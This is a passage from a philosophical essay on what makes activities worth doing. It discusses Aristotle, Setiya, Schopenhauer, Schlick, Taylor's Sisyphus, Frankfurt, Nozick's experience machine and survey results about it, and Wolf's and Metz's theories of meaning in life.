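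The failure of the sceptic's argument does not show that baking is worth the trouble, either. It may still be a waste of time for an ordinary reason, such as nobody wanting the bread. If Weinberg is right that the point of an activity is always separate from the activity, the baker has a more immediate worry than the fate of the universe, because something else might give him the same bread and satisfaction. If Turp and his colleagues are right, nothing else could give him the satisfaction he wants, because it is the satisfaction of baking.

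## Activities that are complete in the doing

A baker who wants the satisfaction of baking has it while he bakes. Most ends are reached only when the activity is finished, as when a man builds a shed. Aristotle gave a test in the *Metaphysics* for telling these two kinds of activity apart, and some philosophers have hoped that the distinction offers a way out of a life spent chasing one goal after another.

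### Aristotle's test

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of action by comparing the present and perfect tenses. Someone who is seeing a thing has, at the same time, seen it, and someone who is thinking has thought. But a person who is building a house has not yet built it, and a person who is learning has not yet learnt. Aristotle calls seeing and thinking *energeiai*, which translators render as "activities" or "actualities", and he calls building a *kinesis*, or "movement". A movement, such as slimming, aims at an end it does not yet contain and stops when it gets there. An *energeia* already contains its end, so there is no point at which it has to stop. Aristotle counts living well and being happy as *energeiai*.

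A woman who is building a house has already built something, perhaps two walls, but she has not built the house. The test works only if one uses the same description in the present and the perfect tense, so much depends on how one describes what a person is doing. Aristotle lists walking as a movement, although a man out for a stroll is walking and has walked. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in thinking that Aristotle means walking from one place to another. On a rival reading, *energeiai* are static conditions rather than things people do, and Setiya admits that it is hard to be sure what the passage is about.

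Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, draws a similar distinction with terms from linguistics. A telic activity, such as walking home or proving a theorem, aims at an end point that finishes it. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such end point. People eventually stop doing these things, but they cannot finish them. Trying to list all the prime numbers is telic because it aims at a complete list, even though nobody could ever complete it.

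### Aristotle on contemplation

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the best activity is contemplation, by which he means reflecting on truths one already understands. Contemplation passes the tense test because it is a form of thinking, but Aristotle gives a different argument here. He says people love contemplation for its own sake because it produces nothing beyond itself, whereas they gain something further from practical activities. Nobody chooses war for its own sake, and a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would be murderous. Statesmen also aim at something beyond politics, such as honour or the happiness of their fellow citizens.

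Living well as a citizen is atelic, meaning that it has no end point, so, as Setiya points out, the complaint about politics is not that it is unfinished. Whether an activity has an end point and whether people do it for its own sake are separate questions. Watching is complete at every moment, but a night watchman does it only to protect the warehouse and earn his wages. Someone who does a crossword for fun aims to fill the grid, but still does it for its own sake.

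Setiya explains that Aristotle counts usefulness against an activity because he asks where its value comes from. Courage in battle is worth having for its own sake, but it gets its value from the good things that war threatens, and everyone would be better off without the war.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill came to a similar thought after a breakdown at twenty. He had been raised to be a reformer, and he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about immediately. He knew he would not. Wordsworth's poems helped him recover because they gave him pleasures that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and would remain once the greater evils of life had gone.

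Setiya agrees that a good life needs more than the relief of suffering, but he doubts that Mill's trouble was a lack of things that are good in themselves. He imagines a scientist who believes that discoveries matter whatever their use. She solves one problem after another and can still feel that her life is only a succession of problems. Completing science would not help her, since she would then have nothing to do. The best life can also include activities that get their value from something else. Composing music is worthwhile because music is worth hearing, but a person who could always listen to music would still miss something if she never composed.

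### Schopenhauer's dilemma

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that everyone was in roughly the scientist's position, only worse. His argument in *The World as Will and Representation* comes to this:

1. At any time, a person either wants something or wants nothing.
2. If she wants something, she does not have it yet, and it is painful to want what one lacks.
3. If she wants nothing, she has nothing to do, and she suffers from emptiness and boredom.
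4. So she suffers either way.

Schopenhauer says that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He thinks that "too easy a satisfaction" brings on boredom, and elsewhere he asks how people would pass the time if every desire were satisfied as soon as it arose.

Premise 2 is an exaggeration. A scientist halfway through a proof would prefer to have finished it, but this preference need not hurt, and she may enjoy each step. Setiya accepts this and restates the dilemma so that it doesn't depend on pain. If a person's goals are what give purpose to her life, then either she fails to reach them, which is bad, or she reaches them and they can no longer guide what she does. She spends her days trying to get rid of the things that give her days a purpose, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". She can always find new goals, and might live for ever, but she would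 treat each new goal the same way.

Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, answers that finished projects often stay in a person's life. A student who completes a philosophy degree can see problems she could not have seen before and is better equipped to work on them. A pianist who has mastered one piece moves on to a harder one. Setiya's description fits goals that people want only to tick off, such as having been to Paris. This is a good reply for anyone whose projects build on one another, but Kauppinen concedes that such progress often slows in middle age. A professor's fourth book may be a big advance for her field, but it changes her life much less than her first did.

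Both versions of the dilemma depend on the assumption that people always want some outcome they have not reached. Someone who wants to be doing what she is already doing has what she wants and still has something to do.

### Schlick on play

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, wrote *On the Meaning of Life* in 1927 partly to answer Schopenhauer. *Moritz Schlick on the value of play* (Pollard, 2021) examines the argument closely. Schlick observes that people spend most of their days on the work they need to do to stay alive. If they did nothing else, they would work to live and live to work, and neither would give meaning to the other. Meaning must therefore come from activities that carry their purpose within themselves, which Schlick calls play. He uses the word much more broadly than for games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits later defined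 as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

Schlick uses "work" to mean anything a person does only for the sake of a result, paid or not. A man who grows marrows only to win the village prize is working, while a potter who sells her pots may be playing. Schlick's main example of play is the artist, but he thinks that tilling fields, weaving cloth and cobbling shoes can all become play. They can be play even if they produce results, he says, as long as the thought of those results does not govern them. He concludes that the meaning of life is youth, by which he means a playful spirit at any age. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one consequence is that a child who dies at ten may well have had a life full of meaning.

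Schlick had already worked out an answer to the boredom half of the dilemma. Vrahimis, in *Russell and Schlick on Work and Play*, finds it in Schlick's 1909 book, which gives an evolutionary account of play. Animals use their eyes and ears to find their way about. When human beings have met their needs for a while, they can look and listen simply because they enjoy it. On this account, people whose wants are satisfied still have things to do, because they can carry on many of the same activities for pleasure. Schlick predicted that play would eventually replace all work, although he worried that modern technology was driving people further from nature and so from this goal.

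Schlick's remark about the thought of the fruit is plausible if he means only that the shoe is not the cobbler's whole reason for working. The thought of the finished shoe still has to guide every stitch. A cobbler who never considered whether his shoes would keep the water out would be a bad cobbler, and he probably wouldn't enjoy the work much.

Schlick also believed that some jobs could never become play. Pollard disagrees, using the example of Rico Medellin, a factory worker described by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Rico performed the same operation almost six hundred times a day. The job allowed him forty-three seconds for each unit, and after five years his best average for a day was twenty-eight seconds. He enjoyed it much as a runner enjoys trying to beat a record. Csikszentmihalyi also gave people pagers that went off at random, and asked them what they were doing when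 this happened. They reported this sort of absorption up to 54 per cent of the time at work, but only 18 per cent in their leisure. Pollard concludes that play is a state a person can reach in almost any activity.

Rico's case supports this, but it also shows that being absorbed in a task does not make it worth doing. He would have been just as absorbed if, without his knowing, every unit had gone straight to the scrapheap. Nor does play have to be atelic. Rico was trying to reach a number, and each attempt took less than a minute, but it was still play because he did it for its own sake.

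### One book under two descriptions

Setiya's answer to Schopenhauer is that people should care more about atelic activities. He told MIT News that these include reading, parenting and thinking about philosophy, and that some of the important things in a person's life should be atelic. People can keep their projects, but he suggests reversing the reasons for them. For example, friends who meet in order to build a matchstick model of a baseball ground could build the model in order to meet.

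Suppose a historian is writing a book about a canal and expects it to take three years. After a year she is writing the book but has not written it. She doesn't reach her goal until she sends off the last chapter, and then it is behind her and she needs another project. If a fire destroys the only copy after thirty months, she has none of what she was working for.

She is also thinking and writing about how the canal came to exist. By ten o'clock on the first morning, she is doing this and has already done it. She may give it up one day, but she can still do more of it after she sends off the manuscript. The fire does not change the fact that she spent thirty months doing it.

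Both descriptions are true of the same mornings at her desk, so she doesn't have to choose between them. She can't do the atelic activity without some telic ones, because thinking about a canal requires tasks that end, such as reading a particular account book or revising a particular paragraph. Setiya admits this, and adds that even a stroll consists of putting one foot in front of the other.

Still, if the historian took the fire calmly because the writing had gone well, people would suspect that she had never cared much about the canal. Setiya can agree, since he holds that telic ends can have value of their own. He is less convincing when he suggests, with "much self-doubt", that people in an ideal life could treat telic activities purely as means. A historian who treated finding out the truth about the canal only as an occasion for writing would hardly be doing history.

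Kauppinen similarly argues that someone trying to solve a problem in the theory of knowledge can't consistently think both that it makes no difference whether she solves it and that trying to solve it is splendid. This is a serious objection to Setiya's tentative ideal, but not to his main advice, because he never says that the projects themselves are worthless.

Kauppinen goes further and argues that "futility is contagious", meaning that if there is no reason to pursue a goal, there is no reason to engage in the activity that serves it. An accountant who does difficult mathematics to swindle pensioners can't console herself with its beauty. That seems right, but her goal is wicked, not merely pointless. The friends who built the matchstick baseball ground may have spent their evenings well even if it is worth nothing and ends up in the bin. A pointless goal spoils an activity that gets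 its worth from the goal, as historical research largely does, but it does much less harm when the goal is mainly an excuse for company.

### Doodlers and surgeons

Nearly any activity is atelic, or complete in the doing, if its description leaves out the end point. A man filling in a tax return is also doing paperwork, and he has done some as soon as he starts. Sisyphus is rolling stones and has already rolled them, so his punishment is complete at every moment. Worrying is atelic too. An activity therefore isn't worth doing just because it has no end point.

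Setiya thinks that a life can have a defect even if everything in it is worthwhile, when the things that matter most to the person are all things she is trying to finish. Atelic activities remedy this only if they are already worth caring about, so he does not need to claim that being atelic makes an activity worthwhile. Philosophy and doodling are both atelic, so his account can't explain why philosophy is better. The difference must lie in what makes a pursuit worth caring about.

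Kauppinen presses the point with the example of a man who gives up his career for aimless walks, smoking weed and hanging out with friends. The man has nothing to finish, but the thought that he will go on like this and then die isn't very cheering. Kauppinen judges a life by whether it merits attitudes such as pride and admiration, and a defender of the quiet life could say that this favours achievers. But the defender would probably point to what a good friend the man is, and his friendships depend on much more than the present moment. Kauppinen says that whether a barbecue is an occasion of friendship depends partly on whether the people there would help one another if one of them lost his job.

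A surgeon could take Setiya's advice in a way Setiya would not want. Suppose she decides that what matters to her is operating. She would then have everything she wanted from the moment she picked up the scalpel, whether or not the patient woke up. A defender of Setiya can reply that she has picked the wrong atelic activity. Looking after patients has no end point either, but she isn't doing it unless she is trying to make this patient well.

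Kauppinen distinguishes between strongly and weakly atelic activities. A strongly atelic activity, such as a stroll, has no aim beyond itself. A weakly atelic activity has a separate aim that people achieve only while they continue the activity, which they can do well or badly. Kauppinen's example is Lisa, who runs a dog shelter as a volunteer. She may not enjoy doing the accounts or scrubbing the floor, but these chores add to the meaning of her life because they are part of caring for the animals. Kauppinen also counts parenting and philosophy as weakly atelic, although Setiya offers them as examples of activities that are complete at every moment. Kauppinen is surely right at least about parenting, because parents who had all they wanted from it at every moment, however their child was doing, would not be good parents.

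Weakly atelic commitments can even cause the kind of crisis Setiya hopes to cure. Kauppinen discusses Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who grew up reading romances that end with a wedding. Marriage and motherhood offered her no such ending, so she looked for the missing excitement in adultery.

The surgeon who cares about looking after patients cares about the right thing, but she loses some of the security that atelic activities were supposed to give her. She does not have all she wants while operating, because the patient may still die. She cannot use up her vocation by practising it, but someone else might end the need for it. Lisa's work, for example, would end if people stopped abandoning their pets. Similarly, the baker could never finish baking, but a free loaf would feed his household without him. Mill's reading of Wordsworth was more secure because nobody had needed him to do it.

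## Whether wanting or enjoying an activity is enough

Setiya advises people to care more about activities that have no end point, but this does not tell them which activities are worth caring about. Perhaps any activity will do if the person wants to do it, or if she enjoys it. These answers differ, since someone can want very much to finish a marathon and hate every mile. Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth is the best-known case for the view that wanting is enough.

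### A temple or a drug

In the chapter *The Meaning of Life* in *Good and Evil* (1970), Taylor uses Sisyphus as a picture of an existence that is meaningless because nothing comes of the work. The hardness of the labour is not the reason, since carrying a pebble up the hill for ever would be just as meaningless. Taylor also imagines one gang of prisoners digging holes and another filling them in, so that their work achieves nothing either.

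He then changes the myth in two ways. In one version the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful, lasting temple, so Sisyphus's work has a point. In the other the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in his veins that makes him long to roll stones. As soon as he gets one to the top he is eager to start on the next, and he can go on doing what he wants for ever.

Taylor first says that the substance that makes Sisyphus want to roll stones adds no meaning, because it changes only how he sees his task. Later in the chapter he takes this back. He argues that human projects do not end in lasting temples either, and describes a ruined farmhouse where a family once talked, sang and made plans. Even if Sisyphus finished a lasting temple after ages of work he hated, he could then only look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Migrating birds would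 be no better off in a cage with plenty of food, because the flying is what counts for them. Taylor concludes that the meaning of a life comes from within, from the will to do what one is doing.

The argument about boredom compares a Sisyphus who hated building a temple with one who loves rolling stones endlessly. A Sisyphus who loved building, and went on from one temple to the next, would have both what he wanted to do and a result. Most people would rather be him than the Sisyphus who loves rolling stones because of a drug. The family in the farmhouse were not much like Sisyphus either. They wanted to raise cattle, but the cattle also fed them, and their sofa was comfortable while it lasted.

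Taylor later gave up this view. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, published in the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 1999, he says that a Sisyphus who enjoyed his task because of a drug would merely be content with a meaningless existence. He also adds conditions to his temple example. Sisyphus is a beast of burden if other people build the temple without his knowledge, and he is still a slave if he can see it going up. His life becomes meaningful only when he designs the temple himself and it is truly beautiful. His satisfaction with it is not enough, since a man might be deeply satisfied with an enormous ball of string. Taylor concludes that only creative lives are meaningful, such as those of painters, composers, poets and philosophers.

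This goes too far the other way. A nurse who does for her patients what good nurses have always done creates nothing new, but her work hardly seems meaningless for that reason. On this view, the baker's work would lack meaning too, because his loaves are much like other people's. The article also doesn't address the boredom that worried Taylor in 1970. A Sisyphus who has finished a temple of his own design still has eternity ahead of him, and he will need another project to avoid boredom.

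### Frankfurt on caring

Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people need final ends to have something worthwhile to do, defends a more careful version of Taylor's early view. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he argues that a desire does not by itself give people any reason to act. It gives them the problem of whether to accept the desire as their own. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. Some philosophers would say that he has a weak reason to do it, outweighed by much stronger reasons. Frankfurt says that he has no reason at all, because he rejects the desire with revulsion. It occurs in him as a muscle spasm might, and he does not really want to kill his son.

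Taylor's Sisyphus gets his impulse to roll stones from a drug, but this would not trouble Frankfurt, who thinks people make a desire their own by accepting it now, whatever its history. Sisyphus's love of stones is his own if he considers it and is willing to be moved by it, but not if he feels driven up the hill against his will.

Caring about something goes beyond wanting it and involves regarding it as important to oneself. Frankfurt's central claim is that if a person cares about something, it is therefore important to him. Love is the chief kind of caring, and he regards it as a matter of the will and the source of practical reason's authority over us. A child is important to his mother because she loves him, and her love is not based on a judgment that he is valuable. She may be tempted to give him up and find that she cannot, because she would be betraying herself.

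The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three arguments for basing meaning on attitudes such as wanting or enjoying. First, a meaningful life seems to be an authentic one. A man who becomes a lawyer only to please his father may do useful work and still feel that he is living someone else's life. Second, meaning often comes from absorption in an activity, and people don't become absorbed in activities that bore them. Third, meaning gives a particular person a reason to get out of bed, and telling a man who doesn't care about science that science is valuable doesn't give him one.

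These arguments are good evidence that a person has to care about an activity for it to be worth doing for its own sake, which philosophers who hold the hybrid view, such as Wolf, already accept. They are much weaker evidence that caring is enough.

*The Moral, the Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) challenges Frankfurt's central claim by arguing that caring can blind a person to what is really important to him. For example, a man may be so intent on winning a feud with his neighbour that he fails to notice how much his daughter's visits matter to him. Frankfurt could reply that the feud is important to the man as well. That is true in the sense that he treats it as important, but an account of meaning needs the stronger sense, in which the feud really matters in his life.

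### Hairs, spitting and string

Critics of subjectivism give examples of people who care about silly things. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor mentions someone who maintains exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Wolf's examples are a person who practises long-distance spitting and one who collects a big ball of string. The man with the hairs could be entirely sincere, counting them every morning and getting upset for weeks if a barber made a mistake. He would be true to himself and absorbed in his task, and he would have a reason to get up in the morning. If caring were enough, this would make his life meaningful, but very few people would say that it does.

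Some subjectivists, including Frans Svensson and Raymond Belliotti, accept that it does. This is less absurd than it sounds, because they can say that the man's life has meaning for him even though nobody else need admire it. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* adds that a life devoted to something with no objective value need not be pointless, unproductive or futile. This is believable of the spitter, who may train for years, beat her own record and make friends at competitions, but objectivists value skill and friendship too. The claim is much harder to accept for the man with the hairs, who has neither.

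Other replies restrict the attitudes that count. *A Subjectivist Account of Life's Meaning* (Svensson 2017) counts only "categorical" desires, which partly constitute a person's identity. Cheshire Calhoun counts only things that a person judges she has good reason to value highly for their own sake. Both restrictions exclude passing whims, and Calhoun's would exclude most real string collectors, who probably regard collecting as a bit of fun. But a sufficiently earnest collector could make the judgement that Calhoun requires. If Calhoun also required the judgement to be correct, her view would be objectivist.

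A third view, held by Stephen Darwall and David Wong among others, appeals to the attitudes of a group instead of an individual. On this view, the man's hair-counting has no meaning because nobody else sees any value in it. But it is hard to see why it would gain meaning if twenty people formed a club to do it. The view also seems unfair to pioneers, whose work would have no meaning until other people came to value it.

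Martela (2022), in *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions*, avoids the problem of the club by arguing that people evolved basic dispositions to seek certain psychological and social experiences, and that values such as meaningfulness can rest on these. This might explain why hair-counting seems empty to nearly everyone, even if nothing has worth independently of human beings. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, also denies that the counterexamples require objective value. On a view like Martela's, if humans had evolved to love counting hairs, doing so would be meaningful. A subjectivist can accept that, because such creatures would be very unlike us.

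The English philosopher David Wiggins raises a difficulty for all these replies. If subjectivists are right, whatever the will treats as a good reason is a good reason for it. But Wiggins observes that the will wants reasons that do not come from itself, and that "often it could not go forward unless it thought it had them". When the baker throws out a dense batch, he thinks something is wrong with the bread. If the density mattered only because he minded it, he could solve the problem just as well by no longer minding, but he would not regard that as a solution.

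A subjectivist can answer that people who care about something usually want to go on caring about it. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her son, even if it spared her much worry. The subjectivist can add that Wiggins has described what people need to believe, and that they may be wrong. Both answers are fair, but they don't help someone who has not yet begun to care. A woman who has just retired and is deciding whether to take up the cello or local history will ask what is good about music and about knowing how her town came to be there. If all that mattered were how much she would end up caring, she could settle the question just as well by taking a drug that made her love to roll stones.

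### Nozick's machine

The other simple answer is that an activity is worth doing if the person enjoys it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the idea behind this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), with a thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experience they like. A user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain, and it seems to him that he is writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full, he does not remember plugging in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay out to help others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for the rest of your life.

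Like Moore, he was arguing against hedonism, in this case about what is good for a person. Applied to activities, the argument runs as follows:

1. If enjoyment is all that makes activities worth doing for their own sake, a person who would enjoy life more in the machine loses nothing of that kind by plugging in.
2. Most people who think clearly about their own good would still refuse.
3. The best explanation is that they care about something besides enjoyment, such as really writing the novel.
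4. The best explanation of why so many people care about this is that it is worth caring about.
5. So enjoyment is not all that makes activities worth doing for their own sake.

Nozick suggests that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has spent years in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty.

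Premises 3 and 4 are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation of people's refusal would undermine the argument. One candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain is in an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

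Dan Weijers thought this only moved the bias to the other side, since the machine was now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he wrote a new story about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris has to choose one for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. Students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

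| Survey | Who answered | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in or unplug, with real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in or unplug to a prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Stay in or unplug to wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | 79 students | Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| Weijers | 82 students | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
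| Rowland | 81 online workers | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is a single student. The prison result is much clearer, but status quo bias cannot fully explain it, since the machine was also the status quo in the Monaco version. People evidently also considered how pleasant each life would be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the prison figure, which makes the effect of the reversal look larger than it was. De Brigard also ran a version in which students read that their real lives were nothing like the lives they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent chose to stay.

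The gap between Nozick's story and the story of Boris is about 40 percentage points. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving the stranger a past split between the machine and reality. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine would not work properly. Guido Löhr found similar mistakes in the answers of 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did.

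In his later surveys Weijers asked American online workers whether they would plug into an experience machine themselves. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they would. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and that they would never see them again whether or not they plugged in too. Of these, 68 per cent would plug in. This gives Nozick some support, because the machine offered simulated friends in both versions and the second removed only the real ones. But a hedonist would point out that life outside had also become lonelier and so less pleasant.

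People's choices also depend on the kind of device. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people chose pleasure when offered the machine, and 53 per cent when offered an experience pill. The pill changes how a person feels but leaves him among real things and people, so many who refuse the machine may not object to artificial pleasure as such.

### What is left of the argument

Premise 2 is now in doubt. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, argue that it is false when the story has no distractions, and that premise 3 fails because shifting the status quo changes people's answers so much. Weijers concludes that the story of Boris gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

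This weakens Nozick's side but does not establish hedonism. Weijers's students read that life in the machine was vastly more enjoyable, and 45 per cent of them still chose reality for Boris. Those who chose the machine need not be hedonists. Rowland observes that a person can think that reality matters for its own sake and also that a very large difference in enjoyment matters more. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions* similarly treats the answers as calculations about trade-offs, not as judgments of what is valuable.

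To avoid a trade-off between happiness and reality, Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. A hedonist has to say that they are equally good. In Rowland's survey, which held happiness equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equal. But people who thought they were equal should have split roughly evenly between them, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

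A more serious objection is that people give up no enjoyment by choosing reality in this version. Even someone who is almost certain that only enjoyment matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. So the result is good evidence that most people think reality matters, or might matter, but it does not show how much.

De Brigard (2025) maintains his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, pointing to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But people in Second Life meet and talk to one another, which nobody in Nozick's tank can do.

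None of these surveys asked whether a life in the machine would be meaningful, only which life people would choose or which would be best for the person. Most philosophers think such a life would have little or no meaning. The baker's case suggests why, since the free loaf gives him bread without baking, but the machine would give him only the pleasure of baking, with no baking or bread. Frankfurt can easily explain why the baker would turn the machine down, because the baker cares about baking and not the feeling of baking. But the same explanation covers the man with 3,732 hairs, who would also refuse the machine because he wants to have the hairs.

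## What makes a pursuit worth caring about

The baker and the man with 3,732 hairs both care about what they do, so if baking is the better pursuit, the difference must lie in what they care about. Wolf bases her theory of meaning on this idea. She holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. Someone who only admires the cello from a distance does not yet get meaning from music. She would have to play, teach, raise money for an orchestra or actively affirm its value in some other way.

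Wolf reaches this view by combining two pieces of popular advice, each of which she thinks is half right: find your passion, and get involved in something larger than yourself. She takes "larger than yourself" to mean something whose value has a source outside the person. It cannot refer to size, since Sisyphus's rock may be very large. Nor can it mean "more important", because a man who looks after his frail mother devotes himself to someone who matters exactly as much as he does.

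### A contented Sisyphus and a bored Mother Teresa

Wolf imagines a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman who lives for her goldfish. Both feel fulfilled, but their lives seem to lack something. She says the same of Taylor's Sisyphus, who finds stone rolling fulfilling because of a drug. She can think of only two ways the drug could do this, and in both he has lost something. Either he sees something in stone rolling that isn't there, or the drug has dulled his mind so much that he no longer notices the futility.

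This argument assumes that a person who finds an activity fulfilling also judges it to be good. Wolf supports this by pointing out that nobody would call a ripe peach fulfilling, however delicious it was. A subjectivist could reply that Sisyphus makes no judgement and simply loves pushing his rock, as a dog loves chasing a ball. But then his state is much closer to enjoying a peach, and less obviously related to meaning.

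The goldfish's comfort has some value, and another copy of Tolstoy has a little. Wolf therefore suggests that a pursuit's worth must be in proportion to the time and devotion a person gives it. A man who spends Saturday mornings baking bread easily passes this test, but he might not if he gave up his marriage for it.

To show that caring is necessary too, Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone rolling scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. She thinks that if he neither knows nor cares about this, his life has no more meaning than before. But the example doesn't isolate caring, because Sisyphus doesn't intend to help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better test, in which Mother Teresa does an enormous amount of good but is bored by all of it. Wolf's view seems to imply that the work adds no meaning to Mother Teresa's life. Metz thinks it adds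 some, and would add more if she took pride in it.

Metz is right that it would be odd for a biographer to call a life spent helping the sick meaningless because the work was boring. But boredom is compatible with caring. A woman who gets up at four every morning to wash the sick, and would be distressed if nobody did it, cares about them, however tedious she finds the washing. To test whether caring matters, we have to imagine that she goes only because her superiors send her and would happily stop tomorrow. We are then much less inclined to say that the work gives her own life meaning, although it does the sick just as much good. This suggests that meaning requires commitment but not enjoyment. Wolf doesn't separate the two when she talks of fulfilment.

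Wolf argues that people want worth as well as fulfilment because they can look at their lives from outside and want to think well of what they see. They also want not to be alone, and other people can appreciate a project that is valuable in itself. A scorned artist may keep going because she thinks somebody will understand her work one day. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives an earlier argument of Wolf's, that someone who lives only for her own satisfaction acts as if her happiness were all that mattered, which is very hard to believe. The earlier argument is stronger, because a hair-counting club would give its members company and admiration even though counting hairs isn't worthwhile.

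### Making the world better

Wolf suggests that useful activities are better candidates for worth than useless ones, and challenging activities better than mechanical ones, but she offers no theory of worth. Some philosophers have tried to find a principle that explains it.

The simplest proposal is that a pursuit has worth to the extent that it makes the world better, mainly by improving lives. Peter Singer and Aaron Smuts defend versions of this view. It explains well why vaccinating a whole district is worthwhile and why ordinary stone rolling is empty. It also gives a clear sense in which one life can have more meaning than another.

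But Smuts counts good effects even when the person neither intends nor notices them, so he has to say that the vultures make Sisyphus's life meaningful. Kershnar's *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality* describes two people whose results differ only by luck. They dig identical ditches in circumstances that look the same to both, and both will probably help their neighbours. One succeeds, but the other's ditch unexpectedly creates a swamp, which breeds a new kind of malaria that birds carry to another continent. Kershnar does not believe that the diggers' lives differ in meaning.

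Results do seem to matter somewhat. In Wolf's example, a scientist whose life's work comes to nothing will be bitterly disappointed, and it would be odd to tell her that the failure is irrelevant. But Wolf would remind her that doing research, training students and exercising patience and skill had value whether or not her project succeeded. Claus von Stauffenberg's plot to kill Hitler failed and led to hundreds of deaths, but few people would call his attempt meaningless. Wolf thinks he could have been proud of it even if the world had never heard of it.

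The proposal also leaves open what makes the world better. If only happiness does, a proof in pure mathematics that gives modest pleasure to a few specialists has very little worth. If knowledge and beauty also count, we still need to explain why they do, which was the original question.

### Connecting and contributing

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that people gain meaning by going beyond their own limits and connecting with value outside themselves. He explained this value as "organic unity", the degree to which a thing binds diverse elements into a whole, as a symphony or a good marriage does. His view fits a scholar who joins a tradition of inquiry, or a couple who raise a family. At first Nozick thought that whatever a person connects with must get its own meaning from something further, a regress that could end only in something unlimited, such as God. He later accepted that a link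 to something valuable in itself is enough, which ends the regress much as Aristotle ended his. However, organic unity is a doubtful measure of value. A well-run crime syndicate unites people with very different skills in one complicated enterprise, but that does not make working for it meaningful.

Frank Martela argues that meaning lies in contributing, in making a positive difference to something beyond one's own life. This fits the man with the frail mother, whose work may never reach anyone but her. It is harder to apply to a recluse who teaches himself astronomy until he understands the night sky, and tells nobody. He connects with something beyond himself, so Nozick can count his studies as meaningful, but he contributes nothing. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, commenting on Wolf's lectures, describes a real student of his who was devoted to horses. Her riding did nothing for anyone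 else, but her life does not look meaningless in the way that Sisyphus's does.

Haidt concludes that Wolf does not need objective value. He says nobody reads everything about the history of flagpoles and chooses a college so they can keep sitting on them, because flagpole sitting does not lend itself to such deep engagement. He is probably right, but this fact about flagpoles needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that horses offer more that is worth knowing and doing than flagpoles do.

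People who rescue themselves are another difficulty. Many people would say that a man who stops drinking after thirty years has done the most meaningful thing in his life, even if he lives alone and nobody else benefits. Wolf asks why nursing someone else back to health should give meaning when nursing oneself does not. She answers that meaning depends on being worthwhile from an outside point of view, whereas looking after oneself is valuable in a different way. But an impartial observer would give the drinker's life the same weight as anyone else's. Wolf also counts a runner's or a cellist's efforts to develop her own powers as worthwhile, so she cannot hold that every meaningful project has to benefit someone else.

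### Reason and the fundamental conditions of life

Metz has a theory that covers both outward contribution and self-improvement. Roughly, a life is meaningful insofar as a person uses her reason on the things that explain most about human life. Kershnar, in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, quotes the full formula from Metz's 2013 book. A human person's life is more meaningful, the more that it has these features:

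1. She employs her reason in ways that either "positively orient rationality towards fundamental conditions of human existence" or orient it negatively towards whatever threatens those conditions.
2. She does this without violating certain moral constraints against "degrading sacrifice".
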